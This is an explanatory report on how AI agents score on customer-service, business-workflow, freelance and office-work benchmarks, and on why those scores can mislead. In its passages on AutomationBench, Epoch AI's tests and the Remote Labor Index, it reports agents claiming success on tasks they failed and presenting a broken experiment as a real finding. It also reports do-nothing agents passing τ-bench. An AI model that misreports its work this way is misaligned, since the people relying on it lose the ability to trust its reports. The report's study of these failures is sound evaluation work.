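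Sierra has since corrected the cases, and its *τ-Bench* repository lists more than 75 fixes in the 2026 version. Many came from an audit by Amazon and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

Flaws in the simulated customers are harder to fix. They can make an agent look worse than it is. Yao and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failed retail attempts and traced four to errors or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. Simulated customers can also be too trusting. One who wanted a less bright lamp accepted the agent's suggestion without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in skill and rarely know a company's rules, so a good agent should cope with them.

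That defence is fair for customers who make mistakes, but it doesn't cover customers who are angry, evasive or about to hang up. Mei Davis's instruction describes her as sad and in debt, but it specifies in advance what she will accept. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer test with emotional customers, lists neither τ-bench nor τ²-bench among the benchmarks that simulate emotional behaviour. A high τ-bench score therefore can't be used to predict a company's resolution rate, the share of customer contacts the company counts as settled by the AI without a human agent.

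### Salesforce's tests with customer records

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and complaints. In 2025, its researchers released CRMArena-Pro, a test of AI agents with 4,280 tasks across 19 kinds of business activity, according to The Decoder. The tasks cover sales and pricing as well as customer service.

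*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) reports that the best agents completed about 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message, and about 35% when they had to get the details through conversation. They did best at carrying out set workflows, completing above 83% of these tasks when the request came in a single message. They scored lower in conversation partly because they failed to get information that the simulated user could have supplied.

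CRMArena-Pro also tested whether agents would refuse to reveal confidential information, and they showed little awareness that they should. Telling them to protect such information helped, but it often reduced their success on ordinary tasks.

There appear to be no published CRMArena-Pro scores for current models. The nearest substitute is *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer Salesforce test with 555 tasks in nine business areas. Banerjee, Lan and Cao object that CRMArena-Pro mostly grades answers, whereas an agent with access to company records can give a good answer and still do damage. In one of their examples, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. It used the right tools in the right order and its reply was fine, so the mistake was exposed only by a check of the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled from 155 to 310.

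The new test checks whichever of these matter for a task, and the agent has to pass every check. Of the sixteen models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%, and the top eight were within three points of one another. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not among them. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that grading only the reply would have raised the scores of four models by 10.5 to 11 points.

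Customer support was the hardest area, with an average score of 56%, about 21 points below the next-hardest area. The best score was 68%.

On the 165 tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%. Most failures came from not doing the permitted part correctly. Banerjee and colleagues caution that an agent may avoid a forbidden action only because it failed to act or never had access to the necessary tool. The 91.2% therefore does not measure how often agents recognised a rule and chose to follow it.

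### Business workflows with nobody to ask

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the Zapier test from the previous section, has no customer. The agent cannot ask questions, so it has to find any missing facts in the company's records. The tasks are based on real workflow patterns from Zapier's platform, and the scores come from 657 private tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources.

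Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives a sales task as an example. The message announces that a deal with Meridian Corp has closed, and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The agent has to:

- choose the right record among three companies with similar names
- convert €120,000 to dollars at the newer of two exchange rates in a spreadsheet, which gives $156,000
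- find the customer's current tier, because another row is out of date
- find the email that explains which team handles each tier
- notice an urgent support case on the parent company's account, which means that a second team also needs a message.

Six checks decide the result. Three require the correct record and the two emails. The other three fail an agent that also emails the wrong teams, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone.

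Zapier ignores the agent's own report because agents often claim success when they have failed. In one analysis, a Claude Opus model claimed success in 72% of its failures, and a Gemini model did so in 91%.

Scores have risen fast. The best score was 9.9% when the test was released in April 2026, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September. By early December, the best results in individual areas were 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Google's Gemini 4 models led in every area except human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra was first. These six figures average about 58%, so if the areas are of similar size, no single model can have scored higher than that overall.

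Artificial Analysis runs the same private tasks but scores them more generously. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes nearly 12,000 checks, divided into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. The score is the share of objectives completed without breaking a guardrail, so unfinished tasks can earn credit. In July, the best score was 48.6%, by Claude Fable 5. It is now 79.3%, by Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*.

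GLM-5.2 shares first place on the telecom cases with a near-perfect score, but it scored only 27.8% on these workflows in the July results. Small, older models broke the fewest guardrails, presumably because they do so little. Gemma 3 27B, for example, broke an average of 0.00 per task.

Scores are even lower on other sales tests, which may be harder. RevenueBench covers work from cleaning up sales forecasts to reviewing deals. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page ranks models on it by "all-pass rate", which presumably means strict completion. GPT-6 Astra is first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the page doesn't give their scores or the number of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 18.4% on SnorkelRevOps, a similar test on the same page that requires agents to update business systems.

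AI models scored similarly low on 20 sales tasks in a test by Centific, a company that offers AI labs simulated workplaces for testing and training. Mantravadi, Sampath and colleagues found in *Why AI agents struggle in enterprise sales operations* that the best of five models completed four of the 20 on its first attempt. Centific has an interest in the tasks being difficult, and the sample is tiny, but the test isolates one cause of failure by presenting each of ten assignments in two versions, one with full instructions and one phrased as a colleague might put it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed three of the ten with full instructions and none with the casual wording.

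## Is the finished work good enough for a client or employer?

Agents' finished work is not yet good enough for most commissioned projects. In July 2026, the best agent tested on real freelance projects produced work that a client would accept on about one project in six. Agents do far better on shorter office documents with detailed instructions, where experts rated GPT-5.5's versions at least as good as a professional's in about 85% of comparisons. When the research organisation Epoch AI gave agents some of its own employees' tasks in October, it would have rejected or revised every result.

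In most of the sales and support tests in the previous section, a program checks whether the right records changed. The tests in this section mostly rely on people to open the finished files and check them.

### Real projects from a freelance marketplace

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure automation on work that someone had paid for. The index has 240 projects, most of which freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed. The freelancers reported working more than 6,000 hours and charging $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

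Mazeika and colleagues chose the projects starting from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They dropped categories that need physical presence, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to show, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also dropped work that judges could not easily examine in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They then hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. After several rounds of checks, the final set covered 23 categories, including video animation, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, audio production and data analysis.

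Each project has a written brief, the input files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's deliverable. The agent receives the brief, the input files, and a list of file formats the judges can open. It cannot ask a client questions and gets no feedback from a person.

Three people then compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's, taking the position of a reasonable client. Each gives one of three ratings:

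1. The agent's work is worse, and the client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and the client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

A majority of the judges decides each project's rating, and the automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. In the first round, the judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each rating and agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easy then because almost every deliverable failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents hand in more complex work.

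The standard is more demanding than the rate alone shows. The professional succeeds on every project by definition, and the freelancers had done an average of 2,341 hours of paid work on Upwork. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short of the first on some projects, so a typical human would score below 100%.

The index also leaves out a good deal of remote work, including tutoring, project management and anything else that requires a client or a team. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore score 100% and still do badly at such work. The index also excludes back-end programming, which probably lowers agents' scores, since current models are strong at code.

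Only ten of the projects are public. CAIS and Scale AI keep the rest private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test. In its catalogue of benchmark reviews, Epoch AI labels the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info" instead of giving a verdict.

### From six projects to 38

In the first results, Manus, a general-purpose agent, completed the most projects, but that was only six (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, and GPT-5 completed four. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average.

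Many of the failures were elementary. In their written explanations, the judges described 45.6% of the deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete, 17.6% as having corrupt or unusable files and 14.8% as inconsistent from one file to another, with some deliverables having several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound effects and other audio work, logos and advertising images, written reports, data collection from websites, and interactive charts that an agent could produce by writing code.

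By July 2026 the best rate was more than six times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The number of projects in this table is calculated from the rate.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.9% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
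| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

CAIS's page now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, but some accounts give 16.1%, a difference too small to matter. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported the higher figure on 6 July. It also appears in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a reprint of the CAIS announcement. The 16.1% figure seems to leave out a few projects, because no whole number of successes out of 240 gives that percentage (38 gives 15.8% and 39 gives 16.3%), but 38 out of 236 does.

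The new agents also worked under better conditions than the old ones. In 2025 most agents ran in scaffolds that Scale AI or open-source developers had built. GPT-5 did better that year with text commands alone than when it could use the screen. For the 2026 tests, CAIS ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added a tool for clicking and typing. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when the project needed one.

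CAIS also added what it calls a worker-critic loop, because agents tend to be too pleased with their own work:

1. One agent, the worker, carries out the project and hands in its files.
2. A second agent, the critic, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the deliverable in response to the critic's objections.
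4. The two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the project's budget runs out.

People still make the final judgment, because an AI judge that CAIS tried accepted two to three times as many of the newest models' deliverables as people did. CAIS found that the loop improves the results and lets an agent do better work with a larger budget. Someone who pastes the same brief into an ordinary chat window will therefore probably get worse results than these rates suggest.

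The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but $150 for Fable 5. CAIS says Fable 5 costs more per token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and would have used up a $50 budget on too many projects. The larger budget is fair for testing what each model can do, but the results can't show which model produces more acceptable work for the same money, and part of Fable 5's lead may come from the extra budget.

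These changes make it hard to say how much of the rise since 2025 is due to better models. Opus 4.8 is a newer model than Opus 4.6, but it was also tested with a new set-up. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same set-up apart from the budget, so the 18 extra projects that Fable 5 completed are better evidence of a stronger model. The five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

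Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score above 15.8%.

### What is wrong with the ring

One project that CAIS displays is a jewellery design job. The client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) and wants the same ring with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends). The client provides a reference picture and a table of specifications, and expects an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

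On close examination, CAIS found Fable 5's ring unprofessional, although it is much better than earlier agents' rings and could pass for finished work at first glance. CAIS singled out the prongs (the small metal claws that hold the stone), which had a crude rounded shape. Jewellers usually protect the fragile tips of a marquise stone with V-shaped prongs, so the flaw might be a problem for the person who has to make the ring as well as for the client.

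An agent could meet a long list of requirements for the ring, including a marquise stone, a 3D model and pictures showing gold, and still fail. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists while designing the index, and found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They therefore had the judges rate each deliverable as a whole.

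The other two examples are similar. In one, the agent gets only a recorded voice-over and has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The newer models' animations move more smoothly and fit the recording better. The other is an architecture project in which the client supplies a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The plans have become more accurate and the 3D models more detailed, and Fable 5's are the best of the three. GPT-5.5's most attractive picture came from an image generator instead of its 3D model. But CAIS concludes that no client would accept any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work.

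### Office documents in GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, a test with much higher scores, a month before the Remote Labor Index. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues named it after gross domestic product because they chose its occupations by their weight in the US economy. They took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations within them that are mainly knowledge work and pay the most in total wages. These include lawyers, accountants, nurses, engineers and property managers.

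Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. Each task is a detailed request, often with reference files, for work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a nursing care plan. Experts need about seven hours per task on average.

The model gets one attempt. Another professional from the same occupation then compares its deliverable with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and rates the model's as better, as good or worse. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

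In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5 at 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. This produces chess-style ratings, which rank the models but do not measure the share of work that matches a professional's.

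Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that equals the experts scores somewhat above 50%. For example, if graders call 20% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model scores 60%, from 40% wins and 20% ties. Opus 4.1 was therefore a little below the experts, and GPT-5.5 is well above them on these tasks.

### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and in 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The earlier GPT-5 also scored much higher on GDPval (38.8%) than on the Remote Labor Index (1.7%). In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success.

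Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text and code. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to operate design, video or 3D software and check whether the result looks right. The agents' early successes on the index included reports and interactive charts, which would fit in GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues say that current agents can easily make simple web charts, but that these are a small part of remote work. They read GDPval as evidence that AI can help people in many professions, but do not think it measures whether AI can complete whole projects.

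GDPval's requests also give the model more guidance, since they tend to specify where the relevant data are, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. Patwardhan and colleagues cut such details from the requests to test how much they matter, and GPT-5 did worse because it often failed to work out what was missing. Performance also fell on Centific's sales tasks, described in the previous section, when the testers replaced full instructions with a colleague's casual wording. In a real office, someone has to find out what the client wants before anyone can write such a complete request, and GDPval doesn't measure that part of the job.

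The gap between the two tests comes from how much the request leaves to professional judgement. The ring's specification table may give the size of the stone, but a jeweller would know without being told that the prongs should look finished. Having only one attempt and no chance to ask questions can't explain the gap, because the Remote Labor Index has the same limits and its briefs are supposed to contain all the necessary information.

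A third reason is that freelance projects often have several parts that must fit together. An agent that draws a good floor plan still fails the whole project if its picture of the bathroom doesn't match the plan. Many GDPval tasks require only one document, so there are fewer chances to make a mistake that ruins the work.

Length probably doesn't explain the difference between agents' results on the index and on GDPval. The average project in the index takes a professional about four times as long as the average GDPval task, but CAIS found that agents do no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

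Researchers at Epoch AI studied several tests of this type in February 2026. According to the report summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, they concluded that agents will become more economically useful as their results on such tests improve, but that the tasks are "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

An employer can avoid the problem of self-contained tasks by giving an agent the work its own staff do. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, did this with parts of his job in February 2026. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as completed only if the result is good enough for Ho to want to use it. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and Substack, a newsletter platform. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, transferred only part of the article to Substack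 and made a mess of the footnotes. Ho put the chance that an AI could do the whole task, even very slowly, at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

AI failed all of Ho's tasks. Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first edition, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had to find some of the context. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

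In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded the results against a list of qualities it would expect from an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average score of 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to an AI model.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. A pilot is a small trial that helps researchers decide whether and how to do a larger study. Astra set the models' token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A researcher who saw so many missing answers would normally suspect the set-up, raise the limit and run the trial again. Astra instead presented them as an important finding about what the models could do.

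The mistake is worse than a missing item on a checklist. The experiment ran and the write-up reported a result, but the result was wrong, and a reader could detect the error only by checking the raw runs. If Epoch AI had trusted the result, the larger study would have started from a false premise.

The second task was to design a graphic in Epoch AI's house style, which Fable 5.1 had to work out from many published charts. Those charts all left information out, but the model had no instructions on what to omit. It crammed so much information into its graphic that the main point was hard to see. Epoch AI's own designer, given the same task, produced a clean and simple chart.

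Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear, and worse when they had to learn from examples or use judgement. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

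When a model scores 65%, an employee may still have more than a third of the work left, because the model may have met the easier items and someone has to find the mistakes before correcting them. Hong and colleagues state that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. They suggest that this may be why AI has had less economic effect than its test scores would lead people to expect.

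The test somewhat understates agents' abilities because Epoch AI removed a task they could do. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks this way, the test will always consist of work that AI can't yet do, and the average score may stay well below 100% even as agents do more office work.

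Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top-scoring models on Epoch AI's index of general AI capability (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

These results come from one small research organisation whose staff judged whether AI could do their own work, and 11 tasks are too few for precise scores. The organisation's work is also unusual, since few offices run experiments on AI models. The failures are more informative than the average score, because many jobs involve following a house style and noticing when a result looks wrong.

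### A test that leaves out most of the economy

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, considers it a mistake to test AI on a cross-section of work chosen by share of GDP, as GDPval does. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effects are very uneven and will become more so, and that much ordinary work can't justify the price of the best models. They conclude that anyone tracking those models' progress should test them where they will matter most.

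GDPx, a test released on 1 November, has 206 tasks in 11 fields. The fields include law, finance, chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading and AI research, but not government or real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These two scores understate what the models can do, because their safeguards block some of the tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

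GDPx is useful for ranking the strongest models because none of them scores near the top of the scale. It is of little use for predicting how well a model would work in an ordinary office. A model's failure at chip design is irrelevant to a bookkeeping firm, and the scores are low partly because the problems were deliberately chosen to be hard.

### Three percentages that measure different things

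In the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and the Epoch Automation Reports, agents come closest to professional quality when the request spells out the result and the product is text, code or data. They do worse when quality depends on how something looks or on a standard the client expects but doesn't state. In the index and Epoch AI's tasks, agents also hand in faulty work as finished, a problem CAIS added its critic to counter.

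The scores themselves have different units.

| Test | What the judges decide | What the percentage counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whether a client would accept the work in place of the professional's | Projects accepted | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| GDPval | Which of two unlabelled deliverables is better | Comparisons won or tied | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Which of an employer's requirements the work meets | Requirements met, averaged over tasks | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |

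Suppose an agent writes ten reports, and each meets 13 of an employer's 20 requirements but has a flaw that no client would accept. The agent would score 65% under Epoch AI's method and zero under the Remote Labor Index's. GDPval compares the agent's reports with a professional's, so the agent could score 100% if the professional's were worse, even though no client would accept any of the agent's reports.

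Epoch AI's October results can be roughly compared with the Remote Labor Index by using the share of deliverables Epoch AI would have accepted. It would have sent back all 11, so the share was zero. Adding back the chart-making task raises it to about one in 12, or 8%, for Fable 5.1. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few tasks, but it is much closer to the index's 15.8% than 65% is.

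## How far can the scores be trusted?

The scores are good evidence that agents have improved, and they usually show which of two agents is better if both took the same test under the same conditions. They are weaker evidence of how much work an agent can do. Broken tasks and overly strict grading make agents look worse than they are, while lenient grading, including by AI judges, and training on the test make them look better.

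### Faulty tasks and graders

XLANG Lab's team spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems, which about ten people took two months to fix. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that some websites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the download button that a task depended on. In other cases, the grading program rejected correct work. For example, one task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the program should have accepted both.

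Epoch AI reviewed 361 of the tasks later in 2025, after the repair, and still found serious errors in about 10%, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the user wants to see rental cars available in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grading program also requires noon as the time on both days, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user finds the cells of a spreadsheet too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The grading program checks only that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%.

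XLANG Lab had also changed about 10% of the instructions since the July repair, and about 10% of the tasks relied on live websites. OSWorld-Verified scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

Epoch AI also found that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with typed commands alone. In a further 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short scripts, for example to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. These shortcuts make no difference to an employer who only wants the spreadsheet filled, but they make a high OSWorld score weaker evidence that an agent could handle an old database that can only be used through its screens.

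### How often a recorded failure is wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models first reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed. The reviewers decided whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected good work, or the task was impossible.

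| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

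One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In an AssistantBench task, the agent's search engine returned an error, and the next one required the agent to prove it was human.

The samples are small, and the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 attempts that the two models and two groups of people all examined, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group.

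The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how many failures there are. If an agent is scored as completing 80 of 100 tasks, but three of its 20 failures were wrongly marked, its true score is 83%. The share of failures that are wrongly marked probably rises as agents improve, because they make fewer real mistakes while the broken tasks stay broken. Claude Fable 5 fails 15% of OSWorld-Verified, and if about 10% of the tasks still have serious errors, those errors may cause many of its failures. Subtracting the 10% from the 15% would overcorrect, though, because some of the errors make tasks easier.

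### Passes that the agent did not earn

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit cannot show how often agents pass without doing the work. In 2025, a University of Illinois group led by Daniel Kang looked for such cases while applying a checklist to ten benchmarks. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that in seven of the ten, passing the test did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

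τ-bench is one example. When company policy forbids what a customer wants, the right outcome may be an unchanged database. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged, and in a talk with the same title, *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang uses this do-nothing agent to show that a pass can be meaningless. A passage from the group's paper, which Sayler quotes in a forum post, puts the possible overestimate from such trivial outcomes at 38%. An agent that really tries to help customers would probably gain much less from the flaw, and Sierra has since corrected many of the cases.

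An agent can also genuinely pass a test without producing usable work. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found problems with formatting and general quality in agents' code, and concluded that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents do in practice. Scores can also be lower when a test grades the steps an agent takes as well as the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score is not necessarily more accurate, because an agent might skip a subgoal by finding a legitimate shortcut.

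### An AI judge for freelance work

People still grade the Remote Labor Index, which is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to build an AI judge to replace them. The judge, a leading agent, opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. CAIS tuned the judge on four older agents, adjusting the acceptance threshold until the judge passed about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. CAIS then had the judge grade work from two newer models.

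| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these percentages mean that people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted 43, so people must have rejected at least 28 of the projects the judge accepted.

The judge was much better at ranking. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. CAIS concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but cannot measure how much of the work is acceptable.

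According to CAIS, the judge is lenient because judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, looked good, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes. An agent that cannot operate the software well enough to build the bathroom probably can't check it either. The judge's tuning may have added to the leniency. Older agents' submissions often had missing or corrupt files, which made them easy to reject, so a threshold that suited them could be too lenient for work that looks finished.

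AI judges may do better on ordinary documents. CAIS reports that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI still did not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts.

### Can a judge tell whether a task was done?

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges an easier task than assessing professional quality. The judges had to decide, from a record of someone using a computer, whether the person did what an instruction asked.

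Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each. A recording matched with its own instruction is a valid example. Swapping the two recordings produces invalid examples, in which someone competently completed the wrong task. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 examples, 523 valid and 850 invalid. The median recording has 121 steps.

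The results below are for the 528 hardest pairs, which Lù and colleagues selected because three other models often misjudged them.

| Judge | Valid work rejected | Invalid work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 34.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B without tools | 6.2% | 38.5% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, at 80.9% when valid and invalid examples count equally. The other three scored within two points of one another but made very different mistakes. Gemini rejected a third of the valid examples, and Qwen accepted more than a third of the invalid ones.

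Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which someone had sent a project update to an all-staff channel instead of the correct one. It also rejected a valid recording because it judged a copy of some code to be in the wrong folder. Giving judges tools to search the recording did not always help. GPT-5.5 was 12 points more accurate with Codex than without tools, but Qwen was seven points less accurate with tools.

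On the 683 easier pairs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were both over 92% accurate. The invalid examples are also all near misses, whereas real agents often fail in more obvious ways, such as getting stuck. Judges would probably make fewer errors on a typical set of attempts.

A judge's two kinds of error affect strong and weak agents differently:

reported score = true score × (1 − share of valid work rejected) + (1 − true score) × share of invalid work accepted

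A judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on the hard pairs would give a score of about 16% to an agent that completes 10% of tasks, and about 59% to one that completes 80%. This overrating of weak agents also helps to explain the results on the Remote Labor Index. People rejected 225 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, so a judge had to wrongly accept only one in eight of those to add 28 false successes to the 15 real ones.

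### One model, two set-ups

In XLANG Lab's 2025 tests on OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's o3 model completed between 9.1% and 23.0% of the tasks, depending on how many steps it could take. It completed 56.0% when it ran inside Agent S2.5, a scaffold built for computer use. Both results are valid, but the lower range shows what o3 could do with little help, while the 56.0% shows what a user of the whole product could expect.

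Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies the scaffold as the biggest influence on agents' scores apart from the model. On a coding test, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Models are easier to compare fairly when they all use one standard scaffold, but this may hold some of them back, and testing each in its developer's own product shows more of what it can do. The connection to the model can also affect scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one MiniMax model's τ-bench scores differed by 23 points between two API set-ups.

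Step limits and budgets also affect results, although extra steps on OSWorld 2.0 helped Opus 4.7 much more than they helped GPT-5.5. So does the choice of tasks and runs. For example, Steel.dev notes that GPT-6 Astra's score on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0 is its best result across all effort settings.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models and benefit from high scores. Outside checks of OSWorld 2.0 scores have been fairly reassuring so far. OpenAI and Snorkel AI got almost the same partial score for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July figures were 0.9 points above XLANG Lab's for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 points above Snorkel AI's for Opus 5. But both outside testers helped to create the benchmark, and Steel.dev says that reproductions by anyone else are still rare. Anthropic also used its own Opus 4.8 as the AI judge for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, though AI judges decide less than 12%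 of the total score, which limits the effect of any favouritism.

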